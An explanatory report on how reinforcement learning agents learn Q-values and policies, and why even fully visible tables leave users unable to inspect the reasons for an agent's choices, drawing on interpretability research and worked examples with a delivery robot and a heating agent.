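# Why value-based and policy-based reinforcement learning agents are black boxes to their users

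## How reinforcement learning agents learn values and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The environment is everything the agent acts on. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. The learning method then adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Unlike supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the correct answer, reinforcement learning does not show the agent the right action.

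People in several fields depend on such agents without having helped build them. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes advertising systems that choose an advertisement to suit the web page a visitor is reading, with clicks as the reward, and clinical trials in which the action is the treatment a patient receives. Both are simple cases because the action earns a reward but does not change what comes next. Bista's textbook of the same title (2026) uses longer-running control problems as examples, including drone-assisted communication networks and traffic routing across wide-area networks. The textbook also covers language models. Developers use reinforcement learning to fit a chatbot's answers to human preferences and to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) covers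 another field, in which a programmer may rely on a tool without having trained the agent inside it.

### A small grid

Suppose a delivery robot moves around a floor divided into six cells. It starts in cell D and has to bring a parcel to cell F. The floor in cell E is wet.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D (start) | E (wet floor) | F (delivery point) |

The **state** is the information the agent has when it chooses an action, here the cell the robot is in. The **actions** are moves to a neighbouring cell. The **reward** is +10 for reaching F, −2 for entering E, and 0 for every other move. Reaching F ends the run. The developers set these rewards and give the learning method no other description of the task.

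A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One policy for this floor is to go up from D, along the top row and down into F. Another is to go straight through the wet cell.

To compare the two, the agent needs a single score for a whole run. That score is the **return**, the sum of future rewards with later rewards shrunk by a **discount factor** γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

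G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the detour earns 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, slightly more than the shortcut's −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.00. With γ = 0.8, the detour earns 5.12 and the shortcut earns 6.00, so the shortcut is better. Only the discount factor γ, the weight that the developers put on later rewards, has changed. By Murphy's rule of thumb, a discount factor of 1 − 1/T corresponds to looking about T steps ahead, so an agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 has a horizon of roughly two seconds. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

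### Values, Q-values and advantages

Most environments are less predictable than this floor. A wheel may slip or a person may stand in the way, so the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. Learning methods therefore use the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs.

The **value function** V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy:

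V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow the policy]

The **Q-value** Q(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow the policy]

The **advantage** is the difference between them:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

It measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

If γ = 0.9 and the robot takes the best route from every other cell, the Q-value of going up from D is 7.29 and the Q-value of going right is 7.00. If the policy in D is to choose between the two with equal probability, V(D) is the average of the two Q-values, 7.145. Going up then has an advantage of +0.145 and going right an advantage of −0.145. If the policy is always to go up, V(D) becomes 7.29, the advantage of going up is zero, and the advantage of going right is −0.29. Q-values, state values and advantages all depend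 on the policy as well as on the cell.

As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* explains, an agent that knows the optimal Q-value of every action in every state can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state. This is the **greedy action**, and agents that learn Q-values and choose actions this way are value-based. A greedy agent does not plan when it chooses an action. It needs no map of its environment and no prediction of where an action leads, because the Q-value already sums up the later consequences in one number.

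### One Q-learning update

The agent does not start with the right Q-values. The best-known method for learning them is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, twelve entries for this floor, and corrects one entry after every move:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s′ is the state the move led to, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α (alpha) is the step size, the fraction of the error corrected in each update.

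Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, the table starts at zero, and the robot takes the detour several times. On the third run, it moves right from B to C, a move whose table entry is 2.25. The move earns no reward, so the target is the highest entry for C, 7.50, discounted to 0.9 × 7.50 = 6.75. The old entry is 4.50 below the target. The method adds half of that difference, 2.25, to the old entry, so the new entry is 4.50.

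The estimate has doubled although the robot collected nothing on that move. The whole increase came from another entry in the table, and that entry was wrong, because the true value of moving down from C is 10. Researchers call building one estimate from another **bootstrapping**. It lets the agent learn after every move without waiting for the run to finish. It also passes information about the parcel's value backwards from F, as the entries at the end of each run show.

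| After run | D, up | A, right | B, right | C, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| True value | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

After four runs, the entry for going up from D is still only 0.46, a sixteenth of its true value, and the robot has never tried the wet floor. An agent that was always greedy might never try it. Developers therefore make the agent explore during training. A common method is to take a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the greedy action otherwise. These probabilities don't depend on how close the estimates are. In an example in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*, with two actions and ε = 0.1, the action with the higher estimate gets a probability of 0.95 whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. Boltzmann exploration, which calculates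 the probabilities from the sizes of the estimates, gives that action a probability of nearly 1 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

When its values are stored in a table, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Each of these values is the expected return from taking an action and acting greedily afterwards, even if the agent explored a great deal while learning.

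### One policy-gradient update

A policy-based agent learns the parameters of its policy directly. In the grid, these could be two numbers for cell D, one for "up" and one for "right", which a formula turns into probabilities. If the numbers are equal, each move has a probability of 50%.

The agent tries its policy and records what happened. Suppose it drew "up" and the run earned a return of 7.29, when the average from D was 7.145. The action turned out better than expected, so the method shifts the parameters to make "up" more probable in D. Had the agent drawn "right" and earned 7.00, the action would have turned out worse than expected, and the method would have made "right" less probable. In symbols, with θ (theta) for the parameters and π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s:

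θ ← θ + α [ G − V(s) ] ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term, the gradient, is the direction in which a small change in the parameters most increases the log-probability of the action taken. The sign of the bracket determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far. With a step size of 1, either run raises the probability of "up" from 50% to about 54%.

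Subtracting V(s) is optional, and REINFORCE, the oldest method of this kind, omits it, but the updates are then noisier. Both returns from D are positive, so without the subtraction either run makes its own first move more probable. At the same step size, a single trip across the wet floor would raise the probability of "right" from 50% to about 99.9%. Subtracting V(s) doesn't change the expected update, so the noise averages out over very many runs with small steps, but learning is slow.

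Murphy notes that, for many common kinds of policy, policy-based methods provably converge to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change to its parameters improves. These methods also suit continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. A value-based agent would have to find the highest Q-value among infinitely many angles at every step, whereas a policy can output the centre and spread of a bell curve from which the agent draws an angle.

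### Actor and critic

The policy-gradient update needs V(s), which most modern methods estimate with a value function learned alongside the policy. The policy is called the **actor** because it chooses the actions, and the value function, which guides the actor's learning, is called the **critic**.

The critic also lets the actor learn before a run ends. When the robot has gone up from D to A, the critic's discounted value for A can replace the rest of the return. If the critic has learned V(A) = 8.10 and V(D) = 7.145, the estimated advantage is 0 + 0.9 × 8.10 − 7.145 = +0.145, the same figure that the whole run gave. This is bootstrapping again, here used to train a policy. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (2025), a paper on industrial-style control, lists learning from single steps as one advantage of combining an actor with a critic. The other is that the agent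 no longer has to search for the highest Q-value each time it acts, which can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

After training, only the actor chooses actions, so developers can delete the critic from the finished product without changing the agent's behavior, unless they have added a search procedure that uses the values. For this reason, Murphy classifies actor-critic methods as policy-based, although other writers treat them as a third family. The critic learns V(s) in A2C and Q(s,a) in soft actor-critic. Some recent methods for language models have no critic. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed for training reasoning models, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

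### From a table to a neural network

Twelve table entries are enough for the delivery robot, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and a camera can produce more images than any table could list. In such cases developers replace the table with a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. A value-based agent's network takes the state as input, as a list of measurements or the pixels of an image, and outputs one Q-value per action. An actor's network outputs the action probabilities. Researchers call this deep reinforcement learning when the networks have many layers.

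The learning rules stay much the same when a network replaces the table. Q-learning still computes a target from the reward and the next state's highest Q-value, but it now adjusts all the network's weights slightly to bring the output closer to that target. Because every state shares these weights, a correction made in one state also changes the outputs for others, whereas correcting one entry in a table leaves the rest unchanged.

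This sharing makes large problems feasible, since the agent can act sensibly in states it has never encountered if they resemble ones it has. It also forces compromises. The crudest kind of sharing is to put states into groups and store one value for each group. If cells A and B had to share a value, no number would be right for both, because their true values under the best policy are 8.10 and 9.00. A network makes finer compromises, and where it makes them depends on what it encountered in training. TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built in the 1990s, learned to play with exceptional skill after encountering only a tiny fraction of all positions, but it may choose badly in a large share of the positions that never come up in games between experts.

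Q-learning's convergence guarantee does not hold with a neural network either. The target depends on the same weights that each update changes, so the target moves too, and the estimates can diverge. Bista presents two common ways to stabilize training. One computes targets from an older copy of the network that changes more slowly, and the other trains on stored past moves as well as the latest one.

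A camera image shows only what is in front of the robot, so a single image may not be enough to tell two similar corridors apart. Developers can feed in the last few images together, or use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past from one step to the next. With a recurrent network, the action depends on that summary as well as on the current image.

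## What it means for an agent to be a black box to its user

Someone watching the delivery robot can see which cell it is in and which way it moves. If the robot takes the detour, the watcher may guess that it is avoiding the wet floor, but the move alone does not confirm the guess. A system is a **black box** to a person who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot work out why it produced one output and not another.

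Whether a system is a black box depends on who is asking and what they want to know. In this report, the person asking is the **user**, meaning anyone who did not build the agent but relies on it, supervises it or is affected by its decisions.

### Secrecy, training and complexity

Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* (2016) names three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, a lack of technical training, and the characteristics and scale of machine learning. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, and a programming course would help with the lack of training, but neither would remove the opacity that comes from machine learning.

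In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) explains why a network can be opaque even to its developers. They choose the type of network, the learning method and the training environment, but not the final weights. They can print out every weight and still find it almost impossible to follow how the weights together turn an input into an output. Even with full access and the right training, developers are often the first to ask for explanations.

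Size alone does not make a system a black box. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a room is below 18 °C. A tree with 1,024 endpoints is too large to take in at a glance, but if it is balanced, each decision passes through only ten tests, which a reader can list. The list shows which conditions led to the action, but it does not include the results that made the action worth taking.

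*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three ways a model can be transparent. A model is **simulatable** if a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is **decomposable** if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training method, for example whether anyone can prove that it converges to a unique solution. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Arrieta et al., 2019) treats simulatability as the most demanding, since a simulatable model also has the other two properties. Researchers still use the scheme. For instance, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

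Lipton was writing mainly about supervised learning, where a model's output is usually a prediction. All three tests are about whether a person can follow the calculation or the training, not whether the person can learn what an action was for.

### The same system, different people

Zednik starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the elements the person could cite to explain an output, and they vary with the person's role. In his example, a bank uses a program to estimate the risk of lending to an applicant. The teller has to know the format for entering a date of birth. The employee who approves loans has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk, and a regulator has to find out whether the program associates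 a foreign birthplace with risk. None of them needs to know the internal variables that an engineer would need to know to change the program.

The explanation a person needs also depends on what they already know. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man with lung problems who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address but not the danger needs to be told that the smoke carries carcinogens deep into the lungs, while someone who already knows the danger needs only the address.

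### Interpretable and explainable

Researchers disagree on how to use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability". *NEWRON* (2021) reports that Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive feature of a model, the extent to which a person can understand how it works, and explainability as an active feature, which covers anything that reveals its inner workings. Krajna and colleagues list several competing definitions and note that many papers use the words interchangeably.

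An agent is **interpretable** to a user who can read the reasons for its choices from the agent itself. It is **explainable** if a separate method produces an account of those choices that the user can follow. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, similarly distinguishes intrinsic explanations, which come from a policy that is readable by design, from post-hoc explanations, which a method generates after training.

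A post-hoc explanation can be clear and still be wrong about the agent. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learned to act through reinforcement learning and a second model put its strategy into words. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given. Its sentences could therefore sound plausible without describing how the first model chose its actions.

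### What users ask

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched short videos of household robots or read reports of their work. Many of the questions were about plain facts, with 21.4% about details of what the robot had done and 12.6% about its abilities. Users could find the answers to most of these in a log or a manual.

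Users cannot answer other questions from a log alone. The table lists five that matter for reinforcement learning agents. Its last column follows Saulières in classifying explanations by whether they explain one action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy.

| Question | What an answer needs | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | The results the action was likely to bring, and what made them worth having | One action |
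| Why not that one? | What the alternative would have brought, and where it fell short | One action |
| What will happen next? | The likely next situations, and the agent's actions in them | A sequence |
| What is it trying to achieve? | What the reward counts and what it omits | The policy |
| When will it fail? | The situations in which the agent chooses badly | The policy |

"Why not that one?" is a **contrastive question** because it compares the action with an alternative. In the household study, 28% of the why-questions named an alternative. For example, one participant asked why the robot had thrown the milk away instead of asking first. Wachowiak and colleagues add that people expect a contrastive answer even when they don't name the alternative. A person who asks why the robot chose the orange probably wants to know why it didn't choose another fruit on the table.

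Only 9.8% of the questions were why-questions, and when participants rated the importance of their own questions, these had the second-lowest average of the twelve categories. Questions about how the robot would handle difficulties and make sure that it acted correctly had the highest ratings. This suggests that many users care more about when a robot will fail than about why it took a particular action. But the videos lasted only 35 seconds on average, and no participant had to decide whether to overrule a robot. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) considers people who do have to make that decision, such as operators in air traffic management. They need to judge when to trust an agent and when to take control, and Vouros thinks this requires knowing the agent's objectives and abilities as well as the reasons for its particular choices.

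### A table with nothing hidden

Suppose a heating agent reads the room temperature every half hour and chooses one of four settings. Its developers trained it by Q-learning and published the whole twenty-entry table.

| Room temperature | Off | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 14 °C | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | **5.0** |
| 14–16 °C | 3.0 | 4.5 | **5.3** | 5.1 |
| 16–18 °C | 4.2 | 5.8 | **6.2** | 5.4 |
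| 18–20 °C | 6.5 | **6.9** | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Above 20 °C | **6.8** | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

The table is small, open to inspection and readable without technical knowledge. A tenant can predict the agent's choice every time by finding the right row and picking the highest number, so the table easily passes the simulatability test. Every entry also has an exact meaning, and Q-learning with a table has been proven to converge.

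Now suppose the room is at 17 °C and the agent chooses medium. The tenant, who is comfortable and worried about the bill, asks why it did not choose low. The only explanation in the table is that medium scores 6.2 and low scores 5.8. The tenant cannot tell whether the difference of 0.4 comes from a warmer evening or a cheaper night. The table also does not show how warm the room will be in half an hour, or whether the reward depends on the bill at all. It does show that temperature is the only input, which is a likely source of failure because the agent will heat the room in the same way when a window is open.

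The table seems to explain more than this because the tenant already knows what heaters do. If the developers renamed the rows 1 to 5 and the columns *a* to *d*, every number and every choice would stay the same, but the tenant could no longer tell why *c* is the best choice in row 3. Vouros draws a related distinction between detailed numerical assessments and the qualitative understanding that operators need of the agent's preferences, abilities and objectives, in the terms of their own field.

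The user can therefore find out exactly what the heating agent will do at 17 °C, but the agent is a black box when the user wants to know why it chose medium rather than low. It may not be a black box to its developers, who know the reward and can simulate the house.

Calling the heating table a black box to the tenant departs from a common definition. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) quotes Wadden's account, on which the black box problem arises when people cannot understand the reasons for a decision because they cannot understand the system. By that standard the table is not a black box, since anyone can understand how it works. But the tenant still doesn't know the reasons for its decisions. Zednik observes that, for many people, answering a question about why a system does something means looking at its environment instead of inside it. Here the reasons lie in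 the reward and in how the house warms and cools, and the table contains neither.

### The argument

The heating table is a simple case of a more general argument about value-based and policy-based agents. It has five premises.

1. To inspect a decision is to learn its reasons: the consequences expected from the action, what they are worth, and what the alternatives would bring.
2. A value-based agent chooses by comparing Q-values, and a policy-based agent chooses by the output of its policy.
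3. Those quantities do not determine the reasons. The same numbers are compatible with different reasons.
4. A user cannot read the parameters that produce the numbers as reasons.
5. Reading single choices does not reveal the course of behaviour that they add up to.

If all five are true, the agent is a black box to its users, who cannot inspect its decisions even if they can see every number, parameter and choice.

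"Reasons" here means the facts about consequences, worth and alternatives that would account for the agent's choice, and does not imply that the agent thinks. A user may be able to inspect only some of these reasons, for example by learning what an action was likely to lead to but not how much reward that outcome carried.

Premise 3 alone is not enough to show that the agent is a black box. A user who found no reasons in the Q-values might look for them in the network that produced the Q-values, or might watch the agent for a month and infer them. According to premises 4 and 5, neither method works, though better tools for analysing networks or summarising behaviour could weaken both premises. The argument does not need premise 4 in the heating example, because the Q-values there are stored in a table and there is no network to examine.

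Premise 2 is true of these agents because it describes how developers build them. It does not cover agents that search ahead with a model of their environment and so produce predictions that a user could in principle examine. The following sections test premises 3, 4 and 5. The main objections to premises 3 and 4 come from comparisons with medicine and with human experts.

### Is a proven record enough?

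Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors used both drugs because experience and trials showed that they helped. A plausible theory can also lead to harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. On this view, users should judge an agent by how well it performs in careful tests. If they insist on reasons, they may end up with a less accurate system, which would be worse for patients.

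The objection is right that a hospital can be justified in using a treatment agent that nobody there can inspect, just as it is justified in using lithium. This is consistent with premise 1, which defines inspection but does not make it a condition of use, so calling an agent a black box is not by itself an argument against using it.

A good record is still a limited substitute for reasons, because it covers only the use that somebody tested. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, patients with asthma would have lost the care that was protecting them. The model was accurate about patients under existing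 care, and the hospital should have tested the new use separately. But the staff would first have had to realise that the new use was different, and knowing why the model gave these patients low scores would have alerted them.

An agent's track record is an average over past cases, so it does not show whether the agent is right about a particular one. Suppose a treatment agent has chosen well in 98 of 100 past cases, and a doctor disagrees with its choice for today's patient. The record is a reason to trust the agent, but today's case may be one of the exceptions. If the doctor knew that the choice depended on a blood pressure reading, and that the cuff was faulty, she would have good grounds to overrule it. Lipton gives a milder example, in which a student asks her adviser where to submit a paper and the adviser names a conference without explaining why. The advice may be sound, but the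 student cannot combine it with what she knows herself.

An agent's record also may not cover everything its user cares about. Developers usually score an agent by its return, and a high return shows that the agent is good at earning the reward they wrote. The heating agent could have an excellent record and still spend more than the tenant can afford. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to this kind of mismatch between the formal objective and what matters in practice. Testers can also measure the heating bill, but only if they think to.

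### Are human experts any different?

Lipton points out that people have none of the three kinds of transparency. Nobody can step through the activity of a doctor's brain, and she may decide by one process and explain her decision by another. Some explanations are false. Lipton cites reports that colleges attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as leadership or originality when these words disguised racial or gender discrimination. If society accepts human experts on these terms, it may seem unfair to ask more of an agent.

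Premise 1 requires reasons, though, not a mechanism. A doctor can say that she expects a drug to lower the patient's blood pressure within a week, and that she rejected the alternative because of his kidneys. Her colleagues can compare the first claim with the patient's results and the second with her treatment of other patients who have weak kidneys. These checks can catch some false explanations, but not all. Users can check a Q-value of 6.2 in only one comparable way, by seeing whether the return averages about 6.2. The Q-value includes no separate, testable claim about the action's consequences.

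People can also be black boxes, so agents differ from them only in degree. Vouros notes that people find it much easier to demonstrate how to tie shoelaces than to describe it. If a radiologist can say only that a scan "looked wrong," her judgment of that scan is a black box to her colleagues.

The comparison with people also raises a doubt about premise 2. A description of the doctor's neurons would contain no reasons, but she still has them. Perhaps "it compares Q-values" is likewise a description at the wrong level, and the delivery robot does take the detour to keep its wheels dry. Zednik holds that physical, mathematical and rational explanations of the same system can all be legitimate, and premise 2 is a mathematical description that does not exclude a rational one. But a user who offers a rational description needs evidence for it, and the detour is weak evidence because lowering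 the discount factor alone would send the robot straight through the water.

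## What a Q-value leaves out

Premise 3 is that the numbers an agent compares do not determine its reasons. A Q-value adds up rewards that arrive at different times, and a single reward often combines several kinds of gain and loss. The Q-value also averages over chance outcomes and the paths a run may follow. Many futures have the same total, so a person who sees only the total cannot tell which future produced it.

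### Four sums in one number

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly along either of two routes. The lower route has four coins worth 1 point each. The upper route has nothing until its end, where there is a treasure chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted rewards are:

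| Route | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the lower route scores higher only because its points arrive sooner. A user can't learn this from the Q-values 3.52 and 3.26. If the drone's battery might fail after three moves, its owner would want to know that the lower route earns two coins by then and the upper route earns none.

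Adding up different kinds of reward hides something else. At 17 °C the heating agent chose medium, with a Q-value of 6.2, over low, with 5.8. Suppose its reward is a score for comfort minus a charge for energy. The agent could learn the same two Q-values in two very different houses:

| House and setting | Comfort | Energy | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 1, medium | 9.0 | −2.8 | 6.2 |
| House 1, low | 7.4 | −1.6 | 5.8 |
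| House 2, medium | 7.0 | −0.8 | 6.2 |
| House 2, low | 7.0 | −1.2 | 5.8 |

In house 1, medium costs more, but the extra warmth makes up for it. In house 2, both settings are equally comfortable and medium is cheaper, perhaps because heating now avoids a higher tariff later. A tenant who is already comfortable and worried about the bill has a good reason to overrule the agent in house 1 but not in house 2.

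Averaging over chance removes the difference between a safe action and a gamble:

| Action | Possible returns | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 for certain | 5 |
| Gamble | 0 or 10, with equal probability | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

A value-based agent has no preference between these two actions, but a patient choosing between two treatments might have a strong one. Delay can also lower a Q-value by the same amount as uncertainty. The drone's chest, certain but four moves away, has the same value as an 81% chance of getting the same chest immediately. Some learning methods do record the probabilities of different returns. Towers and colleagues mention one, C51, which learns a probability distribution over the return. Bellemare and colleagues designed it to improve performance, but its output would also distinguish the safe action from the gamble. It would not show the timing or kind of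 the rewards.

### The value-ambiguity theorem

The remaining sum is over future paths. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves, using a small chain of decisions, that nobody can recover the path behind a value after training. Each run starts in s₀ and ends after two moves, with no discounting or randomness.

| State | Action a₀ | Action a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Go to s₁, reward 0 | Go to s₂, reward 0 |
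| s₁ | End, reward 2 | End, reward 1 |
| s₂ | End, reward 1 | End, reward 2 |

The best possible return from s₀ is 2, and the agent can get it through s₁ or s₂. Both Q-values in s₀ are therefore 2, and so is V(s₀). An observer who has only these values cannot tell which path the agent will follow. According to the theorem, value ambiguity makes this kind of post-hoc explanation impossible in any environment with more than one optimal policy. Yau and colleagues conclude that developers have to collect the information needed for such an explanation while the agent learns. The example also counts against training a second model to predict an agent's path from the paths of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

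The proof covers less than the theorem's wording suggests, because it concerns only a single Q-value. Someone who has all six Q-values and the table of moves can work out more. After a₀ the run is in s₁, where the Q-values are 2 and 1, so the agent will take a₀ again and earn 2. The only thing they can't work out is which action the agent takes in s₀, because that depends on how the program breaks ties.

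The table of moves is essential here, though. Suppose a₀ led to s₂ and a₁ led to s₁, with everything else unchanged. All six Q-values would stay the same, but a run that began with a₀ would now pass through s₂. A user who had the complete Q-table but no model of the environment, which describes where each action leads, could not tell the two cases apart. The tenant with the heating table also lacks such a model.

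### What a full table and a model can recover

With both the table and the model, some of the other sums come apart as well. In an environment without chance, the reward for a move is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′)

For the delivery robot, the reward for moving right from D is 7.00 − 0.9 × 10 = −2, and the reward for moving up is 7.29 − 0.9 × 8.10 = 0. Anyone with the finished table, the floor plan and the discount factor can work out that entering the wet cell carries a 2-point penalty, and can list the rewards along either route in order. They still can't learn whether the penalty is meant to protect the robot's wheels or the people it might slide into, because the subtraction gives only the total reward for each move and doesn't separate the kinds of reward within it.

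The subtraction also works only when the table is finished. After four training runs, the robot's entries for going up from D and right from A were 0.46 and 2.53. Subtracting gives 0.46 − 0.9 × 2.53 = −1.82, which wrongly implies that going up from D carries a penalty.

Another approach is to run the agent forward in a simulator and watch. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a method by van der Waa and colleagues that compares the most likely path under the agent's policy with the path a person had in mind. The method requires a fully known model of the environment and ignores every path except the most likely one. Developers without a model can train one, but its small errors accumulate over long runs. Any set of sampled runs also covers only a fraction of what could happen.

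Even a perfect simulation does not show how training arrived at a Q-value. Yau and colleagues trained two blackjack agents, one well and the other on a small, fixed set of stored experience. In a hand where the player's cards added up to 7 and the dealer showed a 5, the badly trained agent's estimates gave too much weight to going bust after taking another card, so it stopped drawing too early. A simulator deals cards at their true frequencies, so it would show what happens after the player takes another card, but not that the agent's estimate rested on different odds.

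A mismatch can also arise in an agent that performs well. In cartpole, a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The physics involves no chance, so every simulation from the same starting point is identical. But the agent received its measurements in coarse bins, 162 combinations in all, and could not tell apart many situations that develop differently, so the future states behind its Q-values were much more spread out than the simulated run. The simulation shows a user what will happen next, but to understand why the agent preferred an action, the user needs to know what went into its estimate.

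### Separating the kinds of reward

Developers can keep this information by using **reward decomposition**. They divide the reward into named types before training, and the agent learns a Q-value for each type as well as the total. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) studied whether bar charts of these values help people. It traces the idea to work from 2003 and 2017 that used it to speed up learning.

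Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned the technique into a way of explaining choices. If the reward is a sum of types c, the Q-value is a sum as well, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages:

R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a), so Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

After each move, the agent updates every component:

Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺) − Q_c(s,a) ]

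Here a⁺ is the action with the highest total in the next state, and every component must use it. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table, each component then converges to its correct value under the standard conditions for Q-learning.

An earlier method called HRA calculates each component's value as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that component, which can lead to absurd choices. In a grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, an HRA agent directly below the treasure should have moved up, but it moved right into a wall and stayed there until the run ended. The components explain the mistake, because the gold component's value was based on fetching the gold afterwards and the treasure component's value was based on taking the treasure. Each forecast made sense alone, but they described different policies, and their sum was higher for hitting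 the wall than for finishing.

To answer a contrastive question, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's components from the other's. They call the result a reward difference explanation:

Δ_c = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

Suppose the heating agent's developers had used six reward types, and the differences between medium and low were these:

| Reward type | Medium minus low |
|---|---|
| Evening comfort | +1.4 |
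| Night comfort | +0.5 |
| Less damp | +0.1 |
| Energy | −1.2 |
| Noise | −0.3 |
| Wear on the boiler | −0.1 |
| Total | +0.4 |

Six bars are still readable, but an agent for a complex game may have more than ten reward types. A **minimal sufficient explanation** shortens the list to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total disadvantage, and the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. Medium's disadvantages total 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6. Evening comfort alone, at 1.4, is not enough to outweigh them, but evening and night comfort together come to 1.9. Without night comfort only 1.4 would remain, which is less than the 1.5 for energy and noise together. The tenant can therefore leave out damp and wear and read that the agent chose medium for evening and night comfort, despite a higher bill and more noise.

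These differences can expose reasons that the developers did not intend. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, developers make learning easier by adding small "shaping" rewards for things like flying slowly and staying close to the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these rewards governed almost all of their agents' decisions. The crash penalty had hardly any influence, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Because the agents landed safely, no one could have noticed this from their landing record.

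MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extend the technique to actor-critic agents by giving the critic one output per reward type. They also point out that a large component may have no effect on the choice. In house 2, comfort is by far the largest part of both Q-values, but it is 7.0 either way, so the choice depends on energy alone. Their measure of **influence** compares the best action under the full Q-value with the best action when one component is missing:

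influence of c in s = ‖ argmax Q(s,a) − argmax [ Q(s,a) − Q_c(s,a) ] ‖

The double bars stand for the distance between the two actions, such as two steering angles. In practice, MacGlashan and colleagues approximate it by comparing the directions in which the versions would push the policy.

Separate components also let a user work out how different priorities would change the choice. If energy counted double in house 1, medium would score 9.0 − 5.6 = 3.4 and low would score 7.4 − 3.2 = 4.2, so low would be the better choice. This calculation needs no new training, but it assumes that the agent would keep following its old priorities after the current move.

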